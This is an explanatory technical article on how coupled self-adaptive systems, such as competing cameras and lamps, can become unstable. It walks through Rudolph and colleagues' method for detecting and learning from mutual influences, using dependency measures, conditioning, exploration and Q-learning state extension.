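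But whoever sets a cap has to assume a maximum number of participants. With k = 0.5, a fourth lamp brings the factor to −1, so the error alternates between 10 and −10, and with a fifth lamp it grows. A standard could set a lower cap, such as k = 0.1, which is safe for up to 19 lamps. But a lamp on its own would then need 22 seconds to remove nine tenths of an error, compared with 2 seconds at k = 0.8. Every user would have slower lamps, including those who never have more than one.

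Delay tightens the limit further. If every lamp responds to a measurement that is one second old, the next error is e(now) − nk × e(one second ago), which dies out only if nk is less than 1. With k at the cap of 0.5, the error dies out with one lamp, oscillates indefinitely with two, and grows with three. Whoever sets the cap therefore has to know how many products there will be and the longest delay any of them will have.

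A stable result can also be a bad one. Suppose the shop's owner wants 500 lux and the railway's owner wants 300, and each has one lamp with k = 0.5. The light soon reaches 400 lux and stays there while, every second, the shop's lamp adds 50 lux to its output and the railway's removes 50. Once the railway's lamp is off, the light rises to the shop's 500 lux. Limiting the gain cannot resolve this conflict, because the owners want different light levels. The shop's original lamps are a simpler case. They shine steadily into the railway's camera, which causes a permanently low reward but no instability.

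It isn't clear what a gain limit would mean for some systems. A lamp can make half a correction, but there is no obvious way for a camera to make half a switch from the doors to the ticket machines. Its engineers could limit how often it turns, but that would only slow the chase between the two cameras. Systems that learn add another difficulty, because their response to the same measurement changes with experience. In 2014 Tomforde and colleagues listed the stability of controllers that adapt during operation as an open challenge.

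Control theory can do more when engineers have access to the systems. Raghavendra and colleagues solved the conflict over processor speed by layering the controllers. When a server exceeds its power limit, the power limiter raises the efficiency controller's utilisation target instead of changing the speed itself, and the efficiency controller then lowers the speed. Because only one controller sets the speed, neither can overwrite the other. This design let them formally guarantee stability, and they tested it in simulations based on records from 180 servers at nine companies. *Discrete control for ensuring consistency between multiple autonomic managers* treats the problem as one of logic and uses a controller to synchronise the managers' actions. Both approaches require a list of the managers and a way to connect them, which the railway and the shop lack.

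The objection therefore defeats the strong form of the argument, that only the systems themselves can handle their couplings. When many devices act on one measurable quantity and someone can estimate their number and delays, a simple limit gives a guarantee that learning systems can't match. Kantert and colleagues conceded that the good behaviour of organic computing systems "cannot be proven", but maintained that such systems can be shown to work well in dynamic environments. A weaker form of the argument still holds, because limits set in advance can't resolve conflicts between goals or improve a stable but poor result, and they fail when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

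The two approaches can also work together. Tomforde and colleagues suggested using conventional control theory for hard constraints, such as human safety, and machine learning for softer aims, such as lower energy costs. Bellman and colleagues proposed that a system's own measure of success should fall whenever it pushes a neighbour into a critical range. Engineers would write that rule at design time, but to follow it at runtime, a system would need to receive the neighbour's status or work out its own effect on the neighbour.

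The lamp example shows how such runtime knowledge could help. In the first second with three lamps, each lamp adds 8 lux and then measures a change of 24 lux. If every lamp then divides its gain by 24 ÷ 8 = 3, the error goes from −14 to −2.8 and then to −0.56, and the concourse settles without anyone having to estimate the number of lamps in advance. It would not be enough for one lamp among many to reduce its gain, since three others with a fixed gain of 0.8 remain unstable even if that lamp stops adjusting its light altogether. The calculation also assumes that only the lamps changed the light. If a cloud passes in the same second, the ratio is wrong, and a single measurement can't separate the cloud's effect from that of another maker's lamp.

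## Detecting that another system affects one's own results

A long series of measurements can separate the effect of passing clouds from that of another maker's lamp if the two change independently. If the measured light is higher on average when the lamp is bright, and clouds are equally common whether it is bright or dim, the lamp must be contributing. *On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner, 2019) presents a general method based on this principle. The method estimates how strongly one system's local reward depends on another system's settings, without a model of how the effect travels between them. An early version appeared in 2015 in *An Online Influence Detection Algorithm for Organic Computing Systems*, by Rudolph, Tomforde and colleagues. The journal version of the 2019 article is titled *Mutual influence-aware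 runtime learning of self-adaptation behavior*.

### The five steps

The method assumes that each system can compute a local reward and has a configuration made up of components, such as a camera's pan, tilt and zoom, that no other system can set. The steps for the railway's camera are as follows.

1. Observe. Once a minute, the camera records its own pan, tilt and zoom and the reward it received.
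2. Distribute. It sends its configuration to the other systems and receives theirs, so each line of its record also contains the shop camera's pan, tilt and zoom.
3. Estimate. It calculates how strongly its own reward depends on the shop camera's pan, then does the same for tilt and for zoom.
4. Evaluate. It decides which of the three values are high enough to count as an influence.
5. Adapt. It takes the influential components into account when it chooses its own configuration.

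Engineers can go through the steps once with a prototype, or the systems can repeat them while running. Each direction of influence needs its own calculation, because the shop's camera may affect the railway's even if the railway's doesn't affect the shop's.

The estimate uses the railway camera's reward because the railway needs to know whether its camera does better or worse when the shop's camera points in a certain direction. Comparing the two configurations would reveal little about this, since both cameras may turn to the west doors at eight simply because the crowd is there.

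Treating each component separately shows which setting matters and saves time. If the shop's camera also has 240 configurations and chooses among them at random, 2,400 minutes of records contain each of its 12 pan positions about 200 times but each complete configuration only about 10 times. However, this method can miss a component that matters only in combination with others.

### Measures of dependency

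The third step needs a dependency measure, a statistic that estimates how strongly two quantities are associated. The best known is Pearson's correlation coefficient. If xᵢ is the shop camera's pan in minute i, yᵢ is the railway camera's reward in that minute, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, it is

corr(X, Y) = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Pearson's coefficient lies between −1 and 1, and values near 0 mean that no straight line describes the relation. It is quick to compute but can miss relations of other shapes. Suppose the shop's camera has only five pan positions in a row, uses them equally often, and dazzles the railway's camera only from the middle one. The railway camera's reward is 5 in that position and 40 in the other four. The coefficient between position and reward is exactly 0, because the rewards to the left and right of the middle are the same.

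Mutual information detects this relation. It measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂[p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is the share of minutes with pan x and reward y, while p(x) and p(y) are the shares for each value alone. The sum covers all combinations of x and y. If pan and reward are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) × p(y), so every logarithm is 0 and the sum is 0. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In the example with five positions, the mutual information is 0.72 bits.

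Rudolph and colleagues compared these two measures with several others, each of which adds something at a price.

| Measure | What it adds | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rank correlation | Applies Pearson's formula to ranks, so it also finds curved relations that only rise or only fall | Can miss relations that change direction, such as dazzle from the middle position |
| Kendall's rank correlation | Counts pairs of samples in which both quantities differ in the same direction, minus pairs in which they differ in opposite directions | Has the same blind spot as Spearman's, and its basic form ignores tied values |
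| Distance covariance | Can find every kind of dependency | Needs the distance between every two samples, almost two million pairs for 2,000 samples |
| Continuous mutual information | Extends mutual information to quantities with infinitely many possible values | Works badly when the values are discrete |
| Maximal information coefficient | Groups continuous values automatically and scales the result to a maximum of 1 | Requires a long search, which in practice uses shortcuts |

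Distance covariance starts with the gap between every two samples, |xⱼ − xₖ| for the setting and |yⱼ − yₖ| for the reward. It adjusts each gap by subtracting the average gap of each of the two samples and adding the overall average. It then multiplies each pair's adjusted setting gap by its adjusted reward gap and averages the products. The result is high if samples with similar settings tend to have similar rewards.

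The maximal information coefficient is calculated by placing a grid over the data, computing the mutual information of the resulting cells, and dividing it by log(min(n₁, n₂)), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of columns and rows. The coefficient is the highest value that any permitted grid yields. The number of cells must be limited because a grid fine enough to give every sample its own cell would show a strong dependency in almost any data. Mumbuveetil Sasankan gives the usual limit as N^0.6 for N samples, or about 95 cells for 2,000 samples.

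The right measure also depends on the kind of setting. Discrete mutual information ignores the order and spacing of values, so it suits categories such as the type of drill in a machine. Most of the other measures need numbers, and the difference between two numbers may not reflect how similar the settings are. For example, a camera points in almost the same direction at 0 and 359 degrees, but a correlation coefficient treats the two angles as far apart.

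### A box that two robots have to push

In the simplest test, two robots, A and B, stand at a heavy box. Each can push or pull, and the box moves only if both push. A receives a reward of 1 if the box moves and 0 otherwise. In his doctoral thesis, *Mutual Influences in Self-adaptive and Autonomously Learning Systems*, Rudolph (2020) calculated how much B's action reveals about A's reward when both robots choose at random with equal probability.

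| | A's reward is 1 | A's reward is 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B pushes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B pulls | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

The combination with probability 0 contributes nothing. The other three give

I = 0.25 × log₂(0.25 ÷ 0.125) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25 ÷ 0.375) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.375) ≈ 0.31 bits

Real robots have to estimate these probabilities from samples, and chance alone can produce a high estimate of mutual information. Suppose the box moves once in four steps, and somebody tosses a coin at every step. If the coin lands heads twice and tails twice, which has a probability of 3/8, the estimated mutual information between coin and reward is also 0.31 bits. The value produced by chance shrinks with more samples but grows with the number of settings, so no fixed threshold suits every case.

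Rudolph and colleagues therefore simulated a notional robot that chooses from the same actions as B but never touches the box. Its estimate shows what chance produces with the same number of samples and options. They ran the experiment 100 times and counted how often B's value was higher than the notional robot's. With most measures, it was higher in the vast majority of runs after 15 steps and in all 100 after 40. Continuous mutual information needed more steps because the actions and rewards are discrete.

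However, beating one notional robot in a single run is weak evidence, because a real robot with no influence would also do so about half the time, barring ties. If the railway's camera simulated 19 notional cameras and required the shop's camera to beat them all, an independent camera would pass only once in 20 attempts. Rudolph and colleagues suggested calculating such a probability, known as a p-value, as a supplement. Their box results show how often the method ranks a real influence above chance, but not how often a decision rule would raise a false alarm.

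The box example also shows that B can influence A's reward without changing A's best decision. If B pushes, A should push too, and if B pulls, A gets nothing whatever it does. A can therefore always push without knowing anything about B. Detecting B's influence is useful only if A can persuade B to push.

### A saw that conceals the influence

Influence is harder to detect with a two-man saw. In a simplified version, the saw moves whenever one robot pushes and the other pulls, and A then receives a reward of 1. A's best action now depends entirely on B's. But if both act at random, A is rewarded half the time whether B pushes or pulls. Each combination of B's action and A's reward has a probability of 0.25, so every term in the formula is 0.25 × log₂(0.25 ÷ 0.25) = 0. The mutual information is therefore 0 bits, despite A's dependence on B.

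The influence appears once A sorts the samples by its own action. When A pushes, the reward is 1 if B pulls and 0 if B pushes, so B's action determines the reward and the mutual information is 1 bit. The same holds in reverse when A pulls. This separate measurement for each value of a third quantity is called conditioning. The conditional mutual information is the average over the groups, weighted by how often each occurs:

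I(reward; B | A) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit

Mumbuveetil Sasankan gives an example with the same structure, in which a system scores 1 if its configuration matches its neighbour's and 0.5 if it doesn't. If the robot uses correlation coefficients, it also has to add their absolute values, because otherwise positive and negative coefficients can cancel out. For the saw, if pushing counts as 1 and pulling as 0, Pearson's coefficient is −1 when A pushes and 1 when A pulls, which add up to 0.

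The saw in the actual experiments had two positions. In the left position, the left robot had to push and the right robot had to pull, and in the right position they had to do the opposite. Rudolph calculated 0 bits without conditioning and 0.31 bits for each of the left robot's two actions. He added the two 0.31 values to get 0.62, although his own formula uses their weighted average, which is 0.31. The doubling doesn't affect a comparison with a notional robot treated the same way, but it would distort a comparison between values with different numbers of groups. If the left robot also sorted the samples by the saw's position, the average would rise from 0.31 to 0.5 bits.

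Without conditioning, the method ranked the real robot above the notional one in only 30 to 50 per cent of 100 runs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the result was lower because Rudolph and colleagues counted the frequent ties as failures. With conditioning, the method ranked the robots correctly in almost every run after 30 steps, or after about 90 with continuous mutual information.

Conditioning on every setting is practical for a robot with two actions, but the railway's camera has 240 configurations. Rudolph and colleagues therefore split each component's values into two groups, such as pan angles below and above 180 degrees, and measured the dependency separately in each group. A rough split keeps more samples in each group but can mix settings that behave differently. Rudolph recommended starting with two groups and adding more only if no dependency is detected.

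He also found that about 100 samples per group were enough in his camera networks. Suppose the railway's camera needs as many and takes one sample a minute. Splitting the ranges of its own pan, tilt and zoom in half gives 8 groups, which would take 800 minutes, or about 13 hours, to sample. Separate groups for all 240 configurations would take 24,000 minutes, or nearly 17 days.

### Three simulated cameras

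Rudolph and colleagues then tested the method on three simulated cameras that each chose their pan, tilt and zoom at random in every step. A camera received a reward of 1 for each object that it and at least one other camera saw at the same time, because a three-dimensional reconstruction needs several views. Cameras 1 and 2 could cover overlapping areas, while Camera 3 was too far away to see anything they could see. Camera 3 took the place of the notional robot, and a run counted as correct if the method gave Camera 2's setting a higher value for Camera 1's reward than it gave Camera 3's setting.

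In the first scene, objects moved only through the area between Cameras 1 and 2. For pan and tilt, most measures were correct in all ten runs after a few hundred steps, while continuous mutual information and the maximal information coefficient took somewhat longer. The influence of zoom was harder to detect, probably because zoom usually changed only the size of a reward and not whether there was one. Only the maximal information coefficient detected it fairly reliably.

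The second scene had the same cameras in the same places, but objects now approached from the north and south, all around Cameras 1 and 2. The basic method did not detect the influence of Camera 2's pan within 2,000 steps, and Pearson's correlation also missed the influence of its tilt. A likely reason is that the scene now resembled the saw. In the first scene, Camera 2 was useful only if it faced the one stream of objects. With objects on all sides, its best direction depended on where Camera 1 was looking.

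To measure the influence of Camera 2's pan, Rudolph and colleagues conditioned on the other five components, which were Camera 2's tilt and zoom and Camera 1's pan, tilt and zoom. They split each of the five into two halves, giving 2⁵ = 32 groups, then calculated a value in each group and added the results. The earlier failures disappeared, and the researchers described the detection as flawless. At 2,000 steps, each group contained only about 62 samples on average.

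The comparison between the two versions is good evidence for conditioning, because the scene and the cameras stayed the same and only the calculation changed. The method's reliability is less certain. Even with a true success rate of only 74 per cent, all ten runs in a series would be correct about one time in 20. A true success rate of 97 per cent would give about the same chance of getting all 100 runs with the box correct. The cameras were also similar to one another and benefited from looking at the same objects, so the scenes didn't test systems with different owners and conflicting goals.

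### Delayed and joint effects

The basic method compares a reward with the settings in the same time step, so it can miss a delayed effect. Rudolph gives the example of a factory that runs a generator on cloudy days and pollutes a river. A fish farm a few kilometres downstream has to switch on its filter only when the pollution reaches it. The remedy, which he and three colleagues had presented in *Towards Discovering Delayed Mutual Influences in Organic Computing Systems* (2017), uses several estimators. One compares the current reward with the current setting, the next compares it with the setting one step earlier, and so on up to the longest delay of interest.

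Rudolph tested this in a simulated factory. One workbench processed a part, which reached a second workbench five steps later. The second received a reward only if it chose the right tool, which depended on the tool the first had used. He ran the simulation 100 times for 700 steps each and tested delays from zero to nine steps. Pearson's correlation and the maximal information coefficient detected the influence at five steps in every run, while continuous mutual information missed it. At the other delays, the real workbench scored higher than a notional one about half the time, as expected by chance, which confirms that a single comparison can't establish an influence.

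A joint influence involves two or more other systems. Mumbuveetil Sasankan and Rudolph both describe two robot arms that have to hold a workpiece while a third robot drills it. If the drilling succeeds only when both arms hold the workpiece, and each does so at random half the time, the probabilities are the same as for the box, and each arm alone yields 0.31 bits. Observing one arm is therefore enough to detect the influence, contrary to what both authors claim. It reveals nothing only if the joint influence has the structure of the saw, for example if the drill works whenever the two arms turn in opposite directions. Rudolph proposed conditioning on the second arm's configuration in such cases, but he didn't test this.

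### Random behaviour and shared settings

The experiments above support conclusions about causes only because every system acted randomly and independently. On a real concourse, the shop's camera might face the west doors during the rush hour, when the railway camera's reward is 40, and the ticket machines at noon, when the reward is 10. The crowd determines both the shop camera's direction and the reward, so if the two situations last equally long, the mutual information between direction and reward is 1 bit, even if the shop's lamps are off and its camera has no effect on the reward.

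Comparing with a notional camera doesn't prevent this error. Its settings are random and don't follow the crowd, so its value is close to 0 and the shop's camera appears highly influential. A better comparison would use the shop camera's settings from the same minute of the previous day, which also follow the crowd's daily rhythm but can't dazzle anyone today. A remaining difference could still come from something unusual about today's crowd, such as a delayed train.

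If the shop's camera chose its direction at random, that would break the link between its direction and the crowd. Random choices by the railway's camera would remove only the false associations that arise from its own settings, so the railway depends on another owner's device for clean evidence. Learning systems already make some random choices to learn the effects of their actions, but their other choices follow patterns and can mislead the estimate.

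The second step creates a similar dependence, because it requires each system to disclose its configuration. Rudolph and colleagues wanted their method to work with systems that are not adaptive or have no mechanism for cooperation. Such a system would still have to report its settings, or the others would need sensors to observe them. The shop's engineers might share pan, tilt and zoom but leave out the lamps' brightness, which they may not regard as a setting. The railway's camera could then at best find a dependency on pan, and its engineers would still have to discover that light is the cause.

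If the shop shares nothing, its camera doesn't appear in the record. The method can therefore identify influential systems only among those that take part in the exchange, though these can include systems the railway's engineers didn't know about at design time. It also assumes that every reported setting is correct, so a partner that sends false reports can corrupt the result.

### Other measures of influence

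Mutual information and correlation measure how closely the reward follows another system's setting, but not how much the reward changes. If the shop's lamps face the doors half the time and reduce the railway camera's reward from 40 to 39 whenever they do, the mutual information is 1 bit and Pearson's coefficient has an absolute value of 1. A drop from 40 to 0 would give the same values. The railway would learn more from the causal effect, which is the difference in average reward if somebody set the shop's camera to one position rather than another. If the shop's camera chooses its positions at random, the difference between the recorded averages directly estimates this effect.

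Rudolph and colleagues discuss an approach by Kok and colleagues for agents, which are systems that choose their own actions. It uses a statistical test to compare the best expected reward when agents choose their actions jointly with the expected reward when they choose separately. Unlike a dependency measure, this comparison shows whether coordination is worth the effort. However, the approach requires agents that are always willing and able to cooperate, and it works only with discrete states and actions.

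In another approach, by De Hauwere and colleagues, agents first learn to act well alone and later test whether their experience still fits what they learned. Rudolph and colleagues rejected this for learning at runtime because it requires the solo phase. But the railway's camera had such a phase before the shop opened. If it had kept records from that time, it could detect a change even if the shop disclosed nothing. It couldn't attribute the change to the shop, since the new coffee kiosk might also be the cause, but the test could prompt the railway to ask its neighbours for their settings.

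In a third approach, joint policy correlation, Lanctot and colleagues train the same group of agents several times from different random starting points. They then compare how well agents perform with their original partners and with partners from other runs. A large drop with the new partners shows that the agents have adapted too narrowly to their original ones. Rudolph and colleagues noted that this measures a different property from influence and requires repeated runs, which a working station can't provide.

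For processes that unfold over time, researchers in several fields use transfer entropy, a form of conditional mutual information. It measures how much the past of one process reveals about the present of another beyond what the second process's own past already reveals:

T = I(present reward; other system's past settings | past rewards)

This helps when the reward changes slowly. If the concourse is busy for an hour, the railway camera's past rewards already predict its next one, and transfer entropy counts only what the shop camera's direction adds to that prediction. Transfer entropy still can't rule out a common cause. If the shop camera has a live feed of train arrivals and turns to the doors a minute before the passengers appear, its direction predicts the railway camera's reward without affecting it.

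Rudolph and colleagues concluded that no existing algorithm could identify influential partners for both discrete and continuous settings without depending on how each system chooses its actions. The newest competing methods they discussed date from about 2017, so their conclusion doesn't cover later ones. The main advantage of their own method over those of Kok and De Hauwere is that it doesn't depend on how each system is controlled, which matters because the railway can't control how another owner's camera makes its decisions.

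## Detecting and using influences while the systems are learning

In the experiments so far, every system chose its settings at random, which few owners would accept for long. A working camera mostly uses the configurations that have earned it the highest rewards, so its settings follow a pattern. If another system's settings happen to follow a matching pattern, a dependency measure gives a high value even though neither system affects the other.

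### Systems that switch in step

Rudolph and colleagues describe two systems, A and B, that each alternate between configurations 1 and 2. A's reward is 0.5 in configuration 1 and 0.8 in configuration 2, whatever B does. If both start in configuration 1 and switch at every step, A receives 0.5 whenever B is in configuration 1 and 0.8 whenever B is in configuration 2. Pearson's coefficient between B's configuration and A's reward is then 1 and their mutual information is 1 bit, the highest values possible here, even though B doesn't influence A's reward. A longer record doesn't correct this, because every new step repeats the pattern.

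If B randomly fails to switch once, the two systems are out of step from then on, and the coefficient for the later steps is −1. A slip halfway through the record would make the two halves cancel out, but one near the end would change little, so the record has to contain many slips. If B skips a switch 5 per cent of the time, 1,000 steps give only about as much evidence about the correlation as 53 independent samples. Rudolph and colleagues concluded that repetitive behaviour doesn't spoil the measurement as long as the two patterns don't stay synchronised.

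Conditioning on A's configuration would also remove this false influence. A's reward is always 0.5 in configuration 1, so there is no variation in reward to attribute to B. But as long as the systems switch in step, B doesn't vary within this group either, so the measured influence would be 0 even if B had a strong effect. No calculation can distinguish a strong effect from no effect unless B's behaviour varies while A's configuration stays the same.

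### What random actions can establish

Learning systems already vary their actions somewhat through exploration, which means deliberately trying random actions to learn their effects. Under a common rule called ε-greedy, a system takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. A system that never explored might keep the first tolerable configuration it found and miss a much better one.

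Random actions can also establish causes, because neither the crowd nor the time of day can affect them. If the shop's camera turns at random, any lasting difference in the railway camera's reward between two directions must come from the direction itself or something that changes with it, such as the beam of the lamps. Medical trials assign patients to a drug at random for the same reason. Comparing the two directions shows that direction matters but not why, since the lamps might dazzle the railway camera's lens or make passengers turn their faces away.

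A record that mixes random and deliberate actions is weaker evidence. In the earlier case, the shop's lamps are off, and the crowd determines both the direction of the shop's camera and the reward of the railway's camera, which is 40 in the rush hour and 10 at noon. If the shop's camera picks one of the two directions at random in a share ε of the minutes, the railway's average reward still differs between the directions by 30 × (1 − ε). With ε = 0.66, the difference is 10.2 and the mutual information is 0.085 bits. With a long record, this would still be enough to beat a notional camera, and the railway would wrongly identify the shop's camera as influential.

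Using only the random actions would solve this problem. Rudolph and colleagues called this the natural approach, but they looked for a compromise because it leaves far fewer samples. Using only random actions also requires the shop to disclose which of its camera's choices were random.

Even then, the approach works only if a random action determines the whole setting. In their first learning experiments, a camera could turn by at most 30 degrees per step, so its direction after a random action still depended on its earlier actions, including the deliberate ones. Since the dependency measure uses the direction and not the latest turn, the crowd's influence can remain in the data. The railway could limit the comparison to steps in which the shop's camera started from the same direction, but this would take many more samples.

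### Q-learning

Rudolph and colleagues controlled their cameras with Q-learning, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The state s is the camera's own pan, tilt and zoom. For every state s and action a, the camera stores a number Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward it will collect if it takes action a now and the best-rated actions afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because a reward k steps after the first is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1.

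After each action, the camera corrects the estimate it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the camera's new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is its highest estimate for any action a′ in that state. The bracket is the difference between the camera's new estimate and its old one. The learning rate α sets how much of this difference is corrected in each update.

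Suppose the railway's camera rates a turn towards the doors at 100, and that α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, as in the experiments. It turns, receives a reward of 40 and reaches a state whose best action it rates at 110. This result suggests a value of 40 + 0.9 × 110 = 139 for the turn, which is 39 above the current estimate, so the estimate rises by 0.1 × 39 = 3.9 to 103.9. The small α prevents a single lucky minute from changing the estimate much. The large γ lets the camera learn sequences of turns, including those that pass several views of an empty wall before reaching the crowd.

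### Detection with less and less randomness

For these experiments, Rudolph and colleagues limited each camera to 12 pan angles, 3 tilt angles and 2 zoom levels, or 72 states. At each step a camera could raise, lower or keep each of the three values, which gives 27 actions and 72 × 27 = 1,944 Q-values. They used the earlier scene in which objects approached Cameras 1 and 2 from the north and south, and again counted a run as correct if Camera 2's setting scored higher than the distant Camera 3's.

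They began with random actions. All measures detected the influence of tilt very reliably within 600 steps. Pan and zoom took longer, but every measure detected them reliably within 10,000 steps, although distance correlation (a scaled form of distance covariance) did much worse with fewer samples. The gradual turns probably contributed to the delay. A camera that turns 30 degrees per step needs at least six steps to face the opposite way, so successive samples are similar.

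The cameras then began to use what they had learned. The share of random actions started at 100 per cent and fell by a tenth of its value every 10,000 steps until it reached 5 per cent. Each estimate used the latest 10,000 steps, so the number of samples stayed the same while behaviour became more regular.

Detection of pan worked well for the first 50,000 steps, during which the share of random actions fell to 66 per cent. After that, some measures ranked the cameras correctly in only about 80 per cent of the ten runs on average. Continuous mutual information still ranked them correctly in every run, even when few actions were random. Detection of tilt declined in a similar way but much less, and the decline began at a lower share of random actions. Zoom was far more sensitive, and its measurement became unreliable.

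Rudolph and colleagues concluded that influential systems can be identified precisely when 66 per cent of actions are random. Their schedule went from 73 to 66 to 59 per cent, so the experiment cannot locate the limit more closely. The figure also applies to one scene and mainly to pan. The success of continuous mutual information needs an independent check, because this measure handled discrete values badly in the earlier tests and the 12 pan angles are also discrete.

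For systems that explore less, Rudolph and colleagues advised removing deliberate actions from the record until random ones make up the required share. In 10,000 steps with 5 per cent exploration, about 500 actions are random. Keeping 258 deliberate ones gives 758 samples, 66 per cent of them random. Collecting 10,000 samples with this mixture would take 132,000 steps, or about 92 days at one step a minute. They reported no test of this remedy. It may not work with gradual turns, because at 5 per cent exploration even a random turn starts from a direction that deliberate actions have largely determined.

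### The price of exploration

Suppose the railway camera's best configuration yields a reward of 40 and a random one yields 5 on average. If the camera explores 5 per cent of the time, its average reward is 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 5 = 38.25. If it explores 66 per cent of the time, the average falls to 0.34 × 40 + 0.66 × 5 = 16.9, less than half as much. The loss is greater for tasks that need two cameras at once, such as three-dimensional reconstruction. If each camera chooses its configuration without exploring 34 per cent of the time, both do so together in about 12 per cent of steps.

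Another problem is that the railway needs the shop's camera to explore, so the shop would have to accept worse pictures to help the railway get better ones. Engineers who control all the cameras can justify this by the total reward, but the shop has no reason to agree unless it expects something in return.

Two systems could explore heavily for a few days, detect their influences and then return to 5 per cent exploration. With one sample a minute, a window of 3,000 samples takes about 50 hours. The window should include the rush hour, because an influence may appear only when the concourse is full, although poor pictures also do the most harm then. The test would also have to be repeated. Rudolph assumed in his experiments that influences stay the same throughout, but recommended measuring continuously with a sliding window of recent samples in real systems, where a camera may partially fail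 or a neighbour may change.

In these experiments, all the cameras also began learning at the same time, so each explored heavily while the others were measuring its influence. The shop's camera, however, joins a railway camera that has been running for a long time and now takes few random actions. If the shop's camera learns from scratch, its early random actions help the railway's camera to detect its influence, but the railway camera's influence on it is harder to detect. If the shop's camera follows a fixed table from the factory, it doesn't explore at all.

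A system can also search more selectively. Metzger, Quinton and colleagues (2019), in *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems*, guide a learner with a feature model, a structured description of a system's options and the combinations it permits. This helps one system search its own options but does not detect influences from other systems. A railway that used such guidance for both purposes would still have to partly randomize the order of the trials, or its camera could synchronize with another system again.

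### Adding a neighbour's setting to the state

Once a system has detected an influence, it can use the influential setting when it makes decisions. Rudolph and colleagues do this by enlarging the learner's state while it runs.

1. Select. After each round of estimates, the camera ranks the other systems' settings by their influence on its reward. It considers only the highest-ranked one, and accepts it only if its value exceeds that of a notional independent system by a chosen factor.
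2. Extend. The camera adds this setting to its state. If the setting has k possible values, each old state s becomes k new states, s′₁ to s′ₖ.
3. Copy. Each new state starts with the Q-values of the old state it came from, so Q(s′ᵢ, a) = Q(s, a) for every action a.
4. Relearn. The camera continues with ordinary Q-learning, and the copies diverge wherever the neighbour's setting makes a difference.
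5. Merge. If later measurements show that the influence was false, the camera combines the k states again and gives each action the average of its k Q-values.

The earlier example of the doors and the ticket machines shows what the extension adds. Suppose the shop's lamps now follow a timer instead of the railway camera's light and spend half the time facing each place. For simplicity, let γ be 0, so that each Q-value estimates only the next reward.

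| Railway's camera watches | Old Q-value, copied to both new states | Value learned when the lamps face the doors | Value learned when the lamps face the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| West doors | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| Ticket machines | 17.5 | 30 | 5 |

Before the extension, the railway's camera can only compare the averages, so it always watches the doors and earns 25 a minute. Afterwards, it starts out preferring the doors in both new states. When the lamps face the doors, watching them earns 10, and with α = 0.1 the estimate for that state falls from 25 to 23.5, then to 22.15. After seven such minutes it is below 17.5, the estimate for the machines. The camera then tries the machines, receives 30 and soon prefers them whenever the lamps face the doors. It now earns 30 in half of the minutes and 40 in the other half, an average of 35.

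Copying preserves useful knowledge in states where the neighbour makes no difference. If the neighbour matters in every state, all the copied values are wrong and the camera has to relearn them.

The rule for merging is Q(s, a) = [Q(s′₁, a) + … + Q(s′ₖ, a)] ÷ k. The preprint correctly describes this step as averaging, but its printed formula omits the division by k. Following that formula when merging 12 pan positions would make every Q-value about 12 times too high. As the camera took actions, their Q-values would fall back towards the real values, while actions it had not tried since the merge would keep their inflated values and look better. The camera would abandon its good choices one after another until it had retried the alternatives.

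Even the correct average gives equal weight to a state the camera visited once and one it visited a thousand times. If the influence was false, all k values estimate the same quantity, and weighting them by the number of visits would usually be more accurate.

### Avoiding a circle of waiting systems

The extended state creates a timing problem. If the shop's lamps affect the railway camera's reward immediately, the railway camera needs the shop camera's direction for the current step, not the previous one. Rudolph and colleagues let the affected system wait until it receives the other system's decision in a message or observes it through sensors. A delayed influence requires no waiting, because the relevant setting was chosen in an earlier step.

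Waiting works when the cameras form a chain, in which the shop's camera decides first, the railway's camera responds, and a third camera responds to the railway's. But if the shop's camera also waits for the third, each of the three waits for another and none can act. Before adding a link, the systems therefore have to check that it wouldn't create a cycle. In mathematical terms, the graph of which system waits for which must be acyclic.

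Because the rule forbids circular dependencies, two systems that affect each other immediately cannot both respond to each other's current choice. One chooses first and the other adapts. This is often good enough if two cameras are meant to film the same passenger, since the second can join the first. If their goals conflict, the order may determine which of them does better, and the rule doesn't specify which should go first.

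The systems could avoid waiting by using each other's previous settings. This information would be only slightly out of date if the cameras turn at most 30 degrees per step, but it could be useless if they can jump to any position.

### What the cameras gained

The extended state had already proved useful in a simulation that Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner presented in 2016 in *A Mutual Influence-based Learning Algorithm*. Two cameras could film the same area, while a third stood apart. The cameras scored 1 for each newly detected object and 2.5 for each one that several of them observed together. Rudolph and colleagues measured the influences before learning began and found that the neighbour's pan mattered most, followed by its tilt.

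They then ran each version of the learner 20 times for 500,000 steps. Cameras without cooperation reached a performance of about 83. Including the neighbour's pan in the state raised this to about 225. Including only the neighbour's tilt gave an average of about 90, because most runs settled on a poor strategy. Including tilt and zoom as well as pan slowed early learning but helped with small improvements later. The comparison supports the detection method well, since the setting with the highest measured influence also brought by far the largest gain.

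A competing method, Distributed W-Learning, reached about 96 at best. It gives each camera extra learners that propose actions on behalf of its neighbours, and the camera carries out the proposal with the highest priority. The researchers tried several weights for the neighbours' proposals, but they chose α and γ in tests with a single camera because a full search would have taken too much computing time. Distributed W-Learning might have done better with other values, but its result would have to more than double to match the other method's.

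The later experiments combined detection and learning. In the three-camera scene, Rudolph and colleagues compared separate learners, learners that had Camera 2's settings in Camera 1's state from the start, and learners that added settings as they detected influences. The separate learners' reward stayed below 16, the top of the scale in the chart in Rudolph's thesis. With the settings included from the start, the reward reached about 25 after 250,000 steps. The learners that had to detect the influence first took longer to reach a similar level, because the neighbour's setting mattered in every state and the copied Q-values were of little use.

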